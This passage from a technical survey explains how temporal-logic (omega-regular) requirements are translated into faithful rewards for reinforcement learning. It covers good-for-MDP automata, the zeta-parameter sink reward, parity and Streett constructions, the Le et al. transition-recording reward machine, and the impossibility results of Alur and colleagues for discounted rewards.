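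Many nondeterministic automata fail this test. *On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova, 2022) gives an example that accepts an *a* followed only by *a*'s, or an *a* followed only by *b*'s, but has to guess at the start which will come. If the two continuations then occur at random with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, every run satisfies the requirement, but the learner guesses correctly with probability at most 2/3.

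The converted Rabin automaton passes because the learner can postpone guessing which Rabin pair the run will satisfy. In a finite MDP, a run settles in some end component with probability 1. If that end component is accepting, it satisfies some Rabin pair, and the learner can commit to that pair after arriving. Waiting doesn't affect acceptance, because a Rabin condition doesn't depend on any finite beginning of the run. The new automaton also accepts nothing that the original rejects, since an accepting run in copy $i$ always satisfies pair $i$. The argument would fail against an opponent, who could wait for the learner to commit and then prevent the run from satisfying the chosen pair.

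The converted automaton is also limit-deterministic, meaning that it has two parts, with all accepting transitions in the second, and is deterministic once it enters the second part. Standard constructions can turn every omega-regular requirement into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton that is good for MDPs.

Designers who start from an LTL formula often get an ordinary nondeterministic Büchi automaton first and then have to convert it. In the standard limit-deterministic construction, the learner must guess a subset of the states the automaton could be in, so the number of extra actions can be exponential. The 2019 paper proposes "slim" automata, in which each state has at most two successors for the same label. A slim automaton built from one with $n$ states can have about $3^n$ states. Schewe and colleagues show that some automata with $n+2$ states have no equivalent Büchi automaton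 that is good for MDPs and has fewer than $2^n$ states. They also show that testing whether a given automaton is good for MDPs is PSPACE-hard, and they give an exponential-time algorithm for it.

Two automata can both be good for MDPs and still differ in how well a learner does with them. Hahn and colleagues tested this in Mungojerrie with the requirement (F G x) ∨ (G F y). With one automaton, a long stretch of x's could lead the learner to commit too early to "x forever"; the other was less prone to this. The test environment had 108 decision nodes in two long chains, and chance decided which one the learner entered. One chain had many x's at first and only y's at the end, and the other had the reverse. After 2,000 episodes, the learner reliably succeeded with probability 1 using the better automaton, but using the other it mostly learned policies that succeeded with probability 0.5.

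### A reward that ends the run

In 2018, Hahn and colleagues proposed the following reward for a Büchi automaton that is good for MDPs. It has one parameter, ζ (zeta), between 0 and 1.

1. Run the environment and the automaton side by side, with the automaton's guesses as extra actions for the learner.
2. At each accepting transition, toss a coin that comes up heads with probability $1-\zeta$.
3. On heads, pay a reward of 1 and end the run. On tails, pay nothing and continue.
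4. Pay nothing for any other transition.

In the mathematical model, heads leads to an extra state, the sink. A policy's expected undiscounted total reward equals its probability of reaching the sink. A program can toss the coin during training without knowing any transition probabilities.

In the grid where the robot can shuttle safely or gamble with a 0.8 chance of success, shuttling now scores 1 and gambling scores 0.8 for every value of ζ, because the reward can be given only once per run.

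Without discounting, though, a robot at the dock can make another trip without committing and still commit next time, so committing now and delaying have the same value. If it always delays, it scores 0. Mungojerrie therefore chooses at random among actions with equal value, which ensures that the robot eventually commits with probability 1. After the commitment, only the promised route has the highest value, so random choice no longer makes the robot alternate.

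### How far the score can be from the satisfaction probability

Let $a$ be a policy's probability of producing an accepting run and $p(\zeta)$ its probability of reaching the sink. It is enough to compare positional policies in the product, because one of them always reaches the sink with the highest possible probability. Under a positional policy, the run eventually enters a set of product states that it never leaves and in which it visits every state again and again. There are two cases:

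- The set contains an accepting transition. The run is accepting, and the program tosses the coin infinitely often, so heads comes up with probability 1.
- The set contains no accepting transition. The run is rejecting, and it can earn the reward only on its way to the set. If it makes $m$ accepting transitions on the way, the probability of a payment is $1-\zeta^m$, which is at most $m(1-\zeta)$.

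Let $f$ be the expected number of these transient accepting transitions, meaning those that occur before the run enters its final set. Then

$$a \;\le\; p(\zeta) \;\le\; a + (1-\zeta)\,f.$$

The score never underestimates the satisfaction probability, and it overestimates it by at most $(1-\zeta)f$.

A finite MDP has finitely many positional policies. Let δ be the gap between the highest satisfaction probability $a^*$ and the next highest, and let $f_{\max}$ be the largest $f$ of any positional policy. If $(1-\zeta)f_{\max} < \delta$, then every policy that is not optimal has a score of

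$$p(\zeta) \;\le\; a + (1-\zeta)f_{\max} \;<\; a + \delta \;\le\; a^*,$$

while the best policy scores at least $a^*$. The reward is therefore faithful. With a gap of 0.1 and 10 transient accepting transitions, this requires $1-\zeta < 0.01$, so ζ must be above 0.99.

For example, suppose a robot has two plans. The careful plan satisfies the requirement with probability 0.9, and its failed runs contain no accepting transitions. The tempting plan begins with ten accepting transitions and then succeeds with probability 0.8. It misses the sink only if none of those ten transitions leads there and the plan then fails, so its score is $1 - 0.2\,\zeta^{10}$.

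| ζ | Careful plan | Tempting plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.93 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.82 |

At $\zeta = 0.9$, the learner picks the worse plan. It ranks the plans correctly from about $\zeta = 0.933$ upwards, well below the 0.99 at which the bound guarantees the correct order. The bound is conservative because it also includes accepting transitions in runs that succeed anyway.

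If some policy satisfies the requirement with probability 1, every ζ works. That policy scores 1. Any policy that can fail scores below 1, however small ζ is, because with positive probability its run follows a path into a rejecting set and every coin on that path comes up tails.

### Tests on 21 small models

The 2018 experiments covered 21 small environments and used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. A model checker with full knowledge of each environment confirmed the probabilities the learner had found.

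| Models | Origin or task | States | Best probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *twoPairs*, *riskReward* | the two grids where the 2014 reward fails | 4 each | 1 |
| *grid5x5*, *trafficNtk* | case studies by Sadigh and colleagues | 25 and 122 | 1 |
| *windy*, *windyKing*, *windyStoch* | Sutton and Barto's textbook | 63, 70 and 70 | 1 |
| *frozenSmall*, *frozenLarge* | the OpenAI Gym collection | 16 and 64 | 0.823 and 1 |
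| *anothergrid* | collect three types of coupon, with at most one of two types of penalty | 36 | 1 |
| *deferred* | early accepting transitions that lead nowhere | 41 | 1 |
| *dpenny* | not described | 52 | 0.5 |
| *slalom*, *devious*, *mdp2*, *mdp3*, *morris*, *arbiter2*, *corridor*, *knuthYao*, *strat1* | various | 3 to 38 | 1 |

In 19 of the 21 models, the best probability is 1, so in theory every ζ gives the right result. Only *frozenSmall* and *dpenny* could have shown what happens when ζ is below a threshold that matters. The results show that the method works on small problems, but they give little guidance on how to choose ζ when the best probability is below 1.

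The *deferred* model shows that ζ can affect what is learned even when, in theory, it should not. The learner chooses once between two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions all along it but ends in a rejecting component, while the second has none but ends in an accepting component. Hahn and colleagues ran Q-learning five times for each value of ζ, with 20,000 episodes of 80 steps, and averaged the results. At low ζ, the learner scored both chains equally and chose at random, so the model checker found a success probability of 0.5. As ζ increased, the success probability jumped to 1. The first chain's score kept falling and reached its true value of 0 at $\zeta = 0.9999$.

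A rough calculation explains the jump. If the bad chain has 20 accepting transitions, which would fit a model with 41 states, its score is $1-\zeta^{20}$. At $\zeta = 0.5$, the score is about one millionth below 1, a gap too small for a learner working from samples to notice. The score is 0.88 at $\zeta = 0.9$ and 0.18 at $\zeta = 0.99$.

A high ζ, however, makes the reward rare. On average, a run needs $1/(1-\zeta)$ accepting transitions to earn it, which is 100 at $\zeta = 0.99$ and 10,000 at 0.9999. At 0.9999, even an episode with 80 accepting transitions has only a 0.8% chance of earning the reward.

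### Two discount factors

Bozkurt, Wang, Zavlanos and Pajic replaced the coin with discounting. In each accepting state, the learner earns $1-\beta$, and the program multiplies all later rewards by β. In all other states, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ, which must be much closer to 1 than β. If γ were 1, this would equal the coin-tossing reward in expectation, with β in place of ζ. Because γ is below 1, delay slightly reduces the return, so a robot at the dock now has a reason to commit.

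Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025) restate the guarantee in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* that a policy's expected return approaches its satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1. β depends on γ and also approaches 1, but more slowly.

The difference in speed matters. Suppose a robot visits an accepting state every ten steps, starting with the first, so that it certainly satisfies a Büchi condition. Its return is

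$$\frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta\gamma^{9}}.$$

With $\beta = 0.99$, the return is 0.99 for $\gamma = 0.99999$ and 0.92 for $\gamma = 0.9999$, but only 0.10 for $\gamma = 0.99$. In the last case $\gamma$ equals $\beta$, and the return is close to the share of accepting steps. The reward then measures frequency again, as it did in the grid with the gamble, where this was the fault.

The 2025 paper addresses how rarely these rewards occur in continuous control tasks, where a robot's position and speed vary smoothly. Its method replaces each yes-or-no label with a probability, so the automaton moves partly to one state and partly to another. A simulator can then calculate how a small change in an action would change the reward. Bozkurt and colleagues report faster training and up to twice the return compared with learning from the yes-or-no rewards. They also give an adjustable bound on the difference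 between the smoothed and original rewards.

### Parity automata record the order of events

A designer who wants to avoid guesses can convert the Rabin automaton into a deterministic parity automaton. The standard method keeps a list of the Rabin pairs:

1. Whenever a red state of a pair occurs, move that pair to the front of the list.
2. Before the move, assign a priority to the step. A green state of the pair in position $j$ gives $2j-1$, and a red state of that pair gives $2j$. If several apply, use the highest, and if none applies, use 0.

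Pairs whose red states stop recurring eventually stay at the back in a fixed order. If one of them has recurring green states, those states give an odd priority higher than any from the pairs further forward. If none does, the highest recurring priority is even. At the dock, the order of the two pairs shows which route the robot took last. Repeating that route gives priority 3, and switching routes gives priority 4.

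A list of $k$ pairs has $k!$ possible orders, so the automaton can grow by that factor.

| Rabin pairs | Copies with a stored commitment | Copies with a stored order, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 120 |
| 10 | 11 | 3,628,800 |

For two pairs, the parity automaton is the smaller one. For larger numbers, the learner's guess saves a great deal of memory.

A parity reward can use a separate coin for each priority, with its own probability of ending the run. A run that ends this way receives a reward of 1 if the priority is odd and 0 if it is even. Higher priorities must have much larger probabilities, so that the highest recurring priority nearly always determines the reward. The reward on the two-state letter automaton in the previous section had this form. Suitable probabilities exist for any finite MDP because, as before, there are finitely many positional policies and the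 score of each approaches its satisfaction probability. Hahn and colleagues also include in Mungojerrie a parity reward from their 2020 work on stochastic parity games.

Learning is slow because the probabilities must be far apart. If each must be 100 times the next lower one and the highest of four is 0.01, the lowest is 0.00000001. A run in which only the lowest priority recurs would then need about 100 million steps to receive its reward.

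The parity reward also lacks the exception for requirements that a policy can meet with probability 1. Suppose a robot can either change routes 20 times and then keep to one route, or change routes once every 1,000 trips forever. Only the first behaviour meets the requirement. With probabilities of 0.0001 for repeating and 0.01 for changing, the first scores $0.99^{20}$, about 0.82, and the second about 0.91. If the designer lowers the probability for repeating to 0.000001, the second score drops to about 0.09, below the first. With the sink reward on the Büchi automaton, the first behaviour scores 1 and the second scores 0, because a robot that keeps changing routes either never commits or fails.

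### Streett conditions move the memory into the controller

Committing to one pair does not work for a Streett condition, such as the one about clients who keep asking, because every pair must be satisfied. A Büchi automaton could guess, for each client, whether the requests will stop or the answers will continue. With $k$ clients, the number of combinations is exponential in $k$, and Hahn and colleagues cite a proof that nondeterministic Büchi automata cannot avoid exponential growth here.

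Their alternative is an alternating automaton, in which an opponent makes some of the choices. At some point, the learner declares that it has reached the end component where it will stay. From then on, whenever a client makes a request, the opponent may challenge the learner to answer that client. The opponent wins only if it eventually sticks to one challenge that the learner never meets, or if the learner never declares. This automaton needs only $k+2$ copies of the original, and the learner can train on it as a game, with a reward similar to the one for Büchi conditions.

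After training, nobody issues challenges, so the controller has to choose which one to act on. It keeps the clients in the order in which they last got an answer. Among the challenges that the learned policy can still meet without lowering its chance of success, it acts on the one for the client who has waited longest. This record has up to $k!$ states, which for ten clients is about 3.6 million, while the learner trains with 12 copies. A running controller only needs to store the current order, whereas a learner with a table of values would have to visit all the orders.

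### How little memory is enough

Research on games also studies how many memory states a player needs to win every winnable game with a given requirement. Casares reports that this number is finite for every omega-regular requirement and that a recent algorithm computes it. For Muller conditions, it equals the number of states in the smallest Rabin automaton that has acceptance marks on its transitions and whose nondeterministic choices can be made from the history alone.

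These results concern the memory a player needs to choose actions, and a faithful reward can need more. For example, a player needs no memory to satisfy the letter requirement, since a one-state Rabin automaton expresses it, but a faithful reward needs at least one more state.

The minimum memory needed for a faithful reward can be determined exactly in one case, where the designer may only copy states of an existing automaton and the labels determine which copy comes next. By the corrected theorem in the previous section, the enlarged automaton must then be able to carry a parity condition for the reward to be faithful. Casares reports that the copying construction from that section produces the smallest such automaton, so one extra copy of *dock* is the minimum in the dock example. If the learner may also make guesses, only bounds like those of Schewe and colleagues are available.

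### Preferences among behaviours that meet the requirement

A satisfaction probability does not distinguish between quick and slow ways of meeting a requirement. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds ordinary rewards to the transitions of a Büchi automaton. The learner first maximises the probability of visiting accepting transitions infinitely often. Among the policies that achieve that maximum, it then maximises the discounted sum of the rewards.

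Their example is a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office. A loose electrical wire blocks the path between rooms A and B. The robot can go the long way round through D and C and then retrace its steps, or it can try to fix the wire, which disables it with probability 1/5. Suppose each path between neighbouring rooms takes one step, a completed round earns 1 and the repair itself takes no time. A safe round takes six steps, and a round after the repair takes four. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the safe patrol is worth about 16.1 and the repair attempt about 19.5, so an ordinary reward machine makes the robot attempt the repair. If the acceptance condition is to complete rounds forever, the safe patrol ranks higher, because it satisfies the condition with probability 1, compared with 0.8 for the repair attempt.

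The rewards can still express preferences among safe behaviours. For example, a robot that has to bring mail and coffee to an office can get a higher reward for collecting the mail first, so that the coffee stays hot.

The 2023 algorithm finds policies that come within any chosen margin ε of the best value. The margin is unavoidable because an exactly optimal policy may not exist. Suppose a robot earns rewards only in one room but has to visit another room infinitely often. It can always gain a little by postponing the next visit, but postponing it forever violates the requirement.

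### A safe ζ depends on the unknown environment

The threshold for ζ depends on the gap δ and on the number of transient accepting transitions, and the learner knows neither. Any fixed value fails in some environment. In the example with the careful and the tempting plan, 69 transient transitions are enough for the tempting plan to win at $\zeta = 0.99$, and 6,932 at $\zeta = 0.9999$. A designer can raise ζ during training but cannot tell from the rewards alone when it is high enough. The variant with two discount factors has the same problem because its guarantee holds only in the limit.

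When some policy satisfies the requirement with probability 1, there is no threshold, and any ζ gives the right optimal policies. A low ζ can still leave the learner unable to tell them from the wrong ones, as happens in the *deferred* model. A learner cannot establish from samples that such a policy exists, because success probabilities of 1 and 0.9999 look alike for thousands of runs. An engineer may know it from the design, for example if the building has a route that avoids the trap.

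## A reward machine that records the transitions it has seen

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024), the source of the petrol-station example, gives a translation that works for every omega-regular requirement and has no parameter like ζ to tune. The reward at each step is either 0 or 1, and the objective is the long-run average reward. The translation requires either knowledge of which transitions can occur in the environment or a memory that records them as they happen.

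### When the designer knows what can happen

In the easy case, the designer knows which transitions have positive probability, but not what the probabilities are. In the building from the first section, the designer knows that the short route can end in the trap, but not how often it does. This knowledge is enough to draw the graph of the product.

A policy that takes only the actions an end component permits can stay in it forever and visit all its states. The component is accepting if, for some Rabin pair, it contains a green state and no red one. The product for the petrol station has five end components. In three of them, the car stays on the road forever with a count of none, one or more than one. In the other two, the count is more than one, and the car can either drive back and forth forever or mix driving and staying. Only the component where the car stays on the road with a count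 of one is accepting.

Giving a reward of 1 for every step that begins in an accepting end component fails, even though a run that meets the requirement settles in such a component with probability 1. Le and colleagues show why with two places, A and B. At A, the robot can stay or go to B. From B, it can only return to A. The requirement is to visit B infinitely often. A and B with all three actions form an accepting end component, so every step earns 1 whatever the robot does. If the robot stays at A forever, its average reward is 1, the maximum, but its probability of satisfying the requirement is 0.

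But this component contains a smaller one, A with the action *stay*, which is not accepting. The translation therefore uses simple components, which permit exactly one action in each state. The only accepting simple component here permits *go* in A and *return* in B. A run that takes only the permitted actions of a simple component visits all of the component's states infinitely often with probability 1, so if the component is accepting, the run is too.

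Every accepting end component contains a simple accepting one, which the designer can find by pruning. If a state has several permitted actions, at least one starts a path that reaches a green state without returning to this state first. The designer keeps that action, deletes one of the others, and drops all states the robot can no longer reach. The remainder is a smaller accepting end component. Repeating this eventually leaves one action per state.

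The designer now makes a numbered list of simple accepting components that covers every product state belonging to any of them. If a state is in several listed components, the one with the lowest number prescribes the action. The reward machine works as follows:

1. Its state is the automaton's state, or a sink called *deviated*.
2. A step earns 1 if it begins in a listed component and the machine is not in *deviated*. Every other step earns 0.
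3. If the robot is in a listed component and takes an action that is not the prescribed one, the machine moves to *deviated* and stays there.

A robot that follows the prescribed actions can move between components where they overlap, but only to one with a lower number, so it eventually settles in one component. Every run therefore has an average reward of exactly 0 or 1. The frequency of green states does not affect this average, because the steps between them also earn 1.

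| Behaviour with places A and B | Satisfaction probability | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Go back and forth | 1 | 1 |
| Stay at A forever | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at A once, then go back and forth | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows that the reward does not rank all policies correctly, but faithfulness does not require it to. Similarly, in the grid with the gamble, shuttling scores 1 and gambling scores 0, although gambling succeeds with probability 0.8.

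This machine gives a faithful reward even for the robot with two routes, where no reward on the dock automaton's steps is faithful. In building R, the only accepting component consists of right trips, and in building L it consists of left trips. Since the machine reads the environment's state as well as the automaton's, it can reward right trips in building R and left trips in building L, even if a coin toss chooses the building. Three automaton states and the sink are enough, so the machine does not have to store the last route.

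### When the learner has to find out

An example in the paper's appendix, retold here with a robot, shows why a reward has to take the possible transitions into account. The robot must charge infinitely often. It can wait at a door that sometimes opens onto a charger, from which it returns to the door. Or it can take a lift, which leads to a permanent charging place with probability 0.99 and to a dead end otherwise.

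If the door never opens, waiting must earn less than charging at the permanent place. If the door opens once in 1,000 attempts, waiting is the better plan because it succeeds with probability 1, but nearly all its steps are still waits. Taking the lift then averages 0.99 per step and waiting for the door about 0.002, if waiting and the dead end earn 0 and all other steps earn 1. Other rewards fail in the same way, because as the chance of opening shrinks, the waiting plan's average gets arbitrarily close to the reward for waiting. Whether waiting should be rewarded depends on whether the door can open, but a Markov reward has to be the same in both cases.

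The general machine finds this out during the run. It stores the automaton's state, a flag that is on or off, and the set $E$ of all product transitions made so far. At the start, the flag is on and $E$ is empty. The machine computes a list of simple accepting components from $E$ alone, as if every transition not yet seen were impossible. Then it applies these rules:

- A step earns 1 if the flag is on and the step begins in a component on the current list. Otherwise it earns 0.
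- If the transition is new, the machine adds it to $E$ and switches the flag on.
- If the transition is already in $E$ and the action deviates from the prescribed one, the machine switches the flag off.
- In all other cases the flag stays as it is.

For the car that should stop at the petrol station exactly once, a run could begin like this:

| Step | Position and count before the step | Action | New transition? | Reward |
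|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | road, none | stay | yes | 0 |
| 2 | road, none | drive to the station | yes | 0 |
| 3 | station, one | drive back | yes | 0 |
| 4 | road, one | stay | yes | 0 |
| 5 | road, one | stay | no | 1 |
| 6 | road, one | stay | no | 1 |
| 7 | road, one | drive to the station | yes | 1 |
| 8 | station, more than one | drive back | yes | 0 |

After step 4, $E$ contains the one accepting component, so staying earns 1 from step 5 onwards, and a car that stayed forever would average 1. The second trip in step 7 still earns 1 because the step begins in the component, but every later step earns 0, and the average falls to 0. At the door, the robot earns nothing until $E$ contains a complete round through it. From then on, every step earns 1, including the waits.

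The flag never switches off in the car's run, because the car can leave the component only once, by a transition that is new then. In the example with places A and B, once $E$ contains all three transitions, a robot that stays at A switches the flag off and earns 0 from then on, because there is nothing new left to find.

A permanent sink would not work here, because a component computed from partial knowledge may not really be closed. Suppose the robot has stood on a charging plate a hundred times, and the plate can give way but has not yet done so. $E$ then shows a closed component. The robot is right to leave it by a familiar path for a solid plate it has not used before, but a permanent sink would deny it any further reward. With the flag, its first step on the solid plate is a new transition and switches the flag back on.

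### Why the machine is faithful

Theorem 12 in the paper is that this construction translates every omega-regular requirement faithfully into long-run average reward. Write $p(\pi)$ for the satisfaction probability of a policy π and $V(\pi)$ for its expected average reward. The theorem follows from two inequalities, which form Lemma 14:

1. For every policy π, $V(\pi) \le p(\pi)$.
2. For every policy π there is a policy π′ with $p(\pi) \le V(\pi')$.

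The first inequality holds because a run with an average reward of 1 meets the requirement with probability 1. The set $E$ can grow only finitely often, so it eventually stops changing, and from some step onwards the run keeps to the prescribed actions of one component in $E$. The robot takes each of these actions infinitely often, so if one could also lead out of the component, with probability 1 it would eventually do so and add a transition to $E$. The component is therefore real with probability 1, and the run meets the requirement. The inequality goes only one way because runs that meet the requirement can still earn 0.

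For the second inequality, let the robot follow π until it first reaches a state in a real simple accepting component, and then take only the actions that the list for the true graph prescribes. The robot has never acted in any such state before, so its first step there is new and switches the flag on, and $E$ contains no competing actions for these states that could make the machine prescribe something else. After finitely many steps, with probability 1, $E$ contains the whole component in which the robot settles, and every further step earns 1. A run that meets the requirement almost certainly reaches such a component, so $V(\pi')$ is at least $p(\pi)$.

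Let $V^*$ and $p^*$ be the highest achievable values. The second inequality gives $V^* \ge p^*$. If a learner finds a policy whose average is within ε of the best, then

$$p(\pi) \;\ge\; V(\pi) \;\ge\; V^* - \varepsilon \;\ge\; p^* - \varepsilon .$$

If the best satisfaction probability is 0.95 and the learned policy has an average reward of 0.93, the policy meets the requirement with probability at least 0.93. With the sink reward for Büchi automata, by contrast, a policy's score can exceed its satisfaction probability.

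This guarantee applies to the true long-run average. If the charging plate gives way once in 10,000 uses, a robot that stands on it earns 1 per step for about 10,000 steps before it fails. An average measured over 1,000 steps would nearly always be close to 1, even though the robot is certain to fail eventually.

### What the record costs

For an environment with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions and an automaton with $|Q|$ states, there are $|S|^2|Q|^2|A|$ conceivable product transitions. Each state of the reward machine consists of a subset of these transitions, an automaton state and one of two flag values. The petrol station has two environment states, three automaton states and two actions, so 72 transitions are conceivable and the machine has up to $6 \cdot 2^{72}$ states.

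| What the designer assumes | Transitions | Machine states, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any product state can follow any other | 72 | about $2.8 \cdot 10^{22}$ |
| The automaton moves according to its rules | 24 | about 100 million |
| The car makes only the moves that exist | 8 | 28 |
| The possible transitions are known in advance | none stored | 4 |

The last two rows need knowledge of the environment, but the third also describes the machine states a program would encounter if it created them only when they occur. Doing so greatly reduces the number of states in this small example, but the number is still exponential in larger environments. For example, if a hall has 20 side rooms that a robot can visit in any order, there are over a million possible records of which rooms it has entered.

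The proof of the second inequality would no longer hold if the machine stored only the environment's transitions, of which eight are conceivable here, and derived the product's graph from them. The robot may have taken an action in the same place earlier, when the automaton was in another state, so the record could contain a competing component that looks closed but isn't, and the machine could prescribe that one instead.

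Some optimal policy depends only on the environment's state and the automaton's state, because the policy π′ in the proof can be chosen that way. The controller therefore does not need the record. A learner that uses a table of values still has to learn separate entries for every record it encounters, because the reward for a step depends on the record.

Le and colleagues acknowledge that the machine is exponentially large, and their paper contains no experiments. They conjecture that when the possible transitions are known, a machine the size of the automaton is minimal. They can only mean this for the worst case, because with places A and B, a Markov reward of 1 for moving and 0 for staying is already faithful.

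### A machine that reads only labels

An earlier theorem by Alur and colleagues appears to contradict this result. They prove that when the requirement is to visit a labelled place such as a charger infinitely often, no reward machine that reads only labels is faithful in every environment under long-run average reward.

Suppose a machine with ten states gives a reward of 1 for each charging step and for the next nine steps. A robot that charges every ten steps gets an average reward of 1, as it should. But a robot that charges every 1,000 steps gets an average of only 0.01, although it also meets the requirement with certainty. The learner would therefore prefer a risky choice that leads to charging at every step with probability 0.9 and to a dead end otherwise, because its expected average is 0.9.

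The general proof uses the same idea. A machine with finitely many states has finitely many cycles, so charging at every step must earn a higher average reward than never charging, by some fixed margin. If a run charges rarely enough, its average reward is hardly higher than that of a run that never charges. A gamble on constant charging then scores higher than rare but certain charging, provided its chance of success is high enough. Adding states lets the machine handle longer gaps between charges, but it still fails when the gaps are long enough.

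The machine by Le and colleagues can handle gaps of any length because it reads the environment's actual states. A robot in a component with a charger and a robot in a dead end occupy different states, even if both produce the same labels for a million steps.

The two results also differ in that the theorem by Alur and colleagues concerns one machine for all environments, while the newer construction builds a machine for given states, actions and labels. Alur and colleagues did not rule out that label-only machines might work if they too could be adapted to the given states, actions and labels. A short argument, which is in neither paper, suggests that they would still fail.

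The following cases share the same states and labels and differ only in their probabilities. In the first, the robot charges at long random intervals forever. In the second, it charges at such intervals many times and then falls into a dead end. The satisfaction probabilities are 1 and 0, but a label-only machine gives the two cases arbitrarily close average rewards if the intervals are long enough and the dead end comes late enough. A third case is a gamble that leads to constant charging with probability 0.5 and to a dead end otherwise. Under a faithful reward, its average must lie between the first two, and so must the average of a similar gamble with probability 0.9. Both gambles must therefore have the same average, which means that constant charging is worth no more than never charging.

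Labels are enough for simpler requirements. Alur and colleagues give faithful reward machines for reaching a place at least once and for never entering a place, and both use only labels. The three-state counter for the petrol station also needs only labels.

### Limits and later alternatives

The construction requires finitely many states and actions, and the machine must observe the states exactly. If a robot's position were continuous, the robot would hardly ever make the same transition twice, so $E$ would never contain a closed component and the robot would never receive any reward.

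Learning is also harder than with an ordinary average reward. Most average-reward algorithms assume a communicating environment, in which some policy leads from any state to any other. A record that can only grow violates this assumption. Le and colleagues still prove that a learner can find an optimal policy in the limit, but they give no bound on how long this takes.

No later paper seems to shrink the general machine, but two avoid it. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, consider only communicating environments and absolute liveness requirements. If a run meets an absolute liveness requirement, it still does after any finite beginning is added. The requirement to settle on one route is of this kind, but "stop exactly once" and "never enter the trap" are not. In a communicating environment, such a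 requirement has a satisfaction probability of 0 or 1. Running the automaton alongside the environment can destroy the communicating property, so Kazemi and colleagues construct reward machines that preserve it. In their experiments, the learner reliably found optimal policies in a single run without resets. Le and colleagues point out that an earlier version of this translation does require tuning, because it needs a large enough penalty and the size depends on the environment.

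*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, by Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), who also worked on the 2024 translation, moves the discovery of transitions out of the reward. The requirement is to visit a target infinitely often, optionally while visiting a second target infinitely often with some minimum probability. The algorithm first samples every action in every state and identifies the end components. It then merges each component and solves an ordinary average-reward problem on the smaller environment, so no reward machine has to record the transitions. This requires a simulator that can start in any state, whereas the simulator described by Alur and colleagues can only reset and step.

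It also requires a known lower bound $p$ on certain transition probabilities. Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs about $1/p + B/\varepsilon^2$ samples for each state and action, where $B$ bounds the expected time before a run settles and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. Wagner and colleagues prove that the $1/p$ term is unavoidable. A transition with probability 0.001 has a 37% chance of going unseen in 1,000 attempts and a 0.7% chance in 5,000. If that transition is the only way out of a component, a learner that has missed it will treat the component as a place where the robot can stay forever, although the robot is bound to leave it.

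## Discounted rewards that prefer a certain crash later to a small risk now

A reward machine can record everything that has happened so far and still be unfaithful if the aggregator is a discounted sum. Suppose the requirement is "never crash". A crash gives a reward of −1, every other step gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.99. A vehicle has two options:

- Option A crashes at once with probability 0.1 and is otherwise safe forever.
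- Option B is safe for 230 steps and then crashes for certain.

Option A has an expected discounted cost of 0.1, and option B has an expected discounted cost of $0.99^{230}$, or about 0.0991. The learner therefore chooses B, which is certain to violate the requirement, even though A meets it with probability 0.9.

A larger penalty does not help. With a penalty of 1,000, the costs are 100 and 99.1. A higher discount factor helps only with this particular delay. At 0.991, option B costs about 0.125 and the learner chooses A, but a certain crash after 255 steps would again cost less than 0.1. In general, a certain crash after $n$ steps costs less than an immediate risk $r$ as soon as

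$$n > \frac{\ln r}{\ln \gamma}.$$

| Discount factor | Delay at which a certain crash costs less than a 10% risk now | The same delay at ten steps per second | Delay for a 1% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 steps | 2 seconds | 44 steps |
| 0.99 | 230 steps | 23 seconds | 459 steps |
| 0.999 | 2,302 steps | 4 minutes | 4,603 steps |
| 0.9999 | 23,025 steps | 38 minutes | 46,050 steps |

Every fixed discount factor below 1 has such a delay.

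### Why no discounted reward machine avoids the problem

Changing the reward, for example by adding a penalty for choosing option B, does not solve this in general. Alur and colleagues prove that, for some fixed set of states, actions and labels, every reward machine with a discounted sum is unfaithful under some transition probabilities. They prove this for the requirement to reach a goal eventually, and note that the proof is easy to modify for safety requirements. The proof does not require the machine to be finite, so the result also covers rewards that depend on the full history.

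When the requirement is "never crash", the argument can be shortened by replacing option B with a road where the vehicle crashes with probability $h$ at each step.

1. Suppose $h = 0$. The road meets the requirement with probability 1 and option A with probability 0.9, so a faithful reward must make the road worth more than A by some margin.
2. Now suppose $h$ is tiny but positive. A vehicle on the road will crash sooner or later with probability 1, so A is the better choice.
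3. If the rewards are bounded, a discounted sum depends almost entirely on the early steps. For small enough $h$, a crash during those steps is so unlikely that the road's value falls by less than the margin. The learner still takes the road.

With the original penalty and a discount factor of 0.99, $h = 0.001$ is small enough, because the expected discounted penalty on the road is about 0.09. A designer who knew $h$ could choose a suitable discount factor, just as one who knew the environment could choose a suitable ζ for the Büchi reward.

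Some translations alter the environment, for example by adding coin tosses that end the run. Alur and colleagues also prove that if the program simulating the altered environment takes at most one real step per simulated step, no alteration can turn "never crash" into a discounted reward such that policies close enough to optimal for it are always nearly optimal for the requirement. They leave open whether an unbounded number of real steps per simulated step would help.

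The long-run average reward ranks the two options correctly. If every step before a crash gives 1 and every later step gives 0, option A averages 0.9 and option B averages 0. But the learner still has to find out from samples which option is which.

### What 100,000 samples can miss

Suppose an action leads to a crash with probability one in a million. In 100,000 tries, the chance of seeing this happen even once is

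$$1 - (1 - 0.000001)^{100{,}000} \approx 0.095.$$

More than nine times out of ten, the learner's data look exactly as they would if the action were safe. But a vehicle that repeats the action forever will crash with probability 1.

The usual standard for learning from finite data is PAC, or "probably approximately correct". The designer chooses a permitted error ε and failure probability δ. After some number of samples $N$, the learner must output a policy whose value is within ε of the best, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number $N$ may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Discounted rewards are PAC-learnable, and $N$ needs to grow only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the size of the environment.

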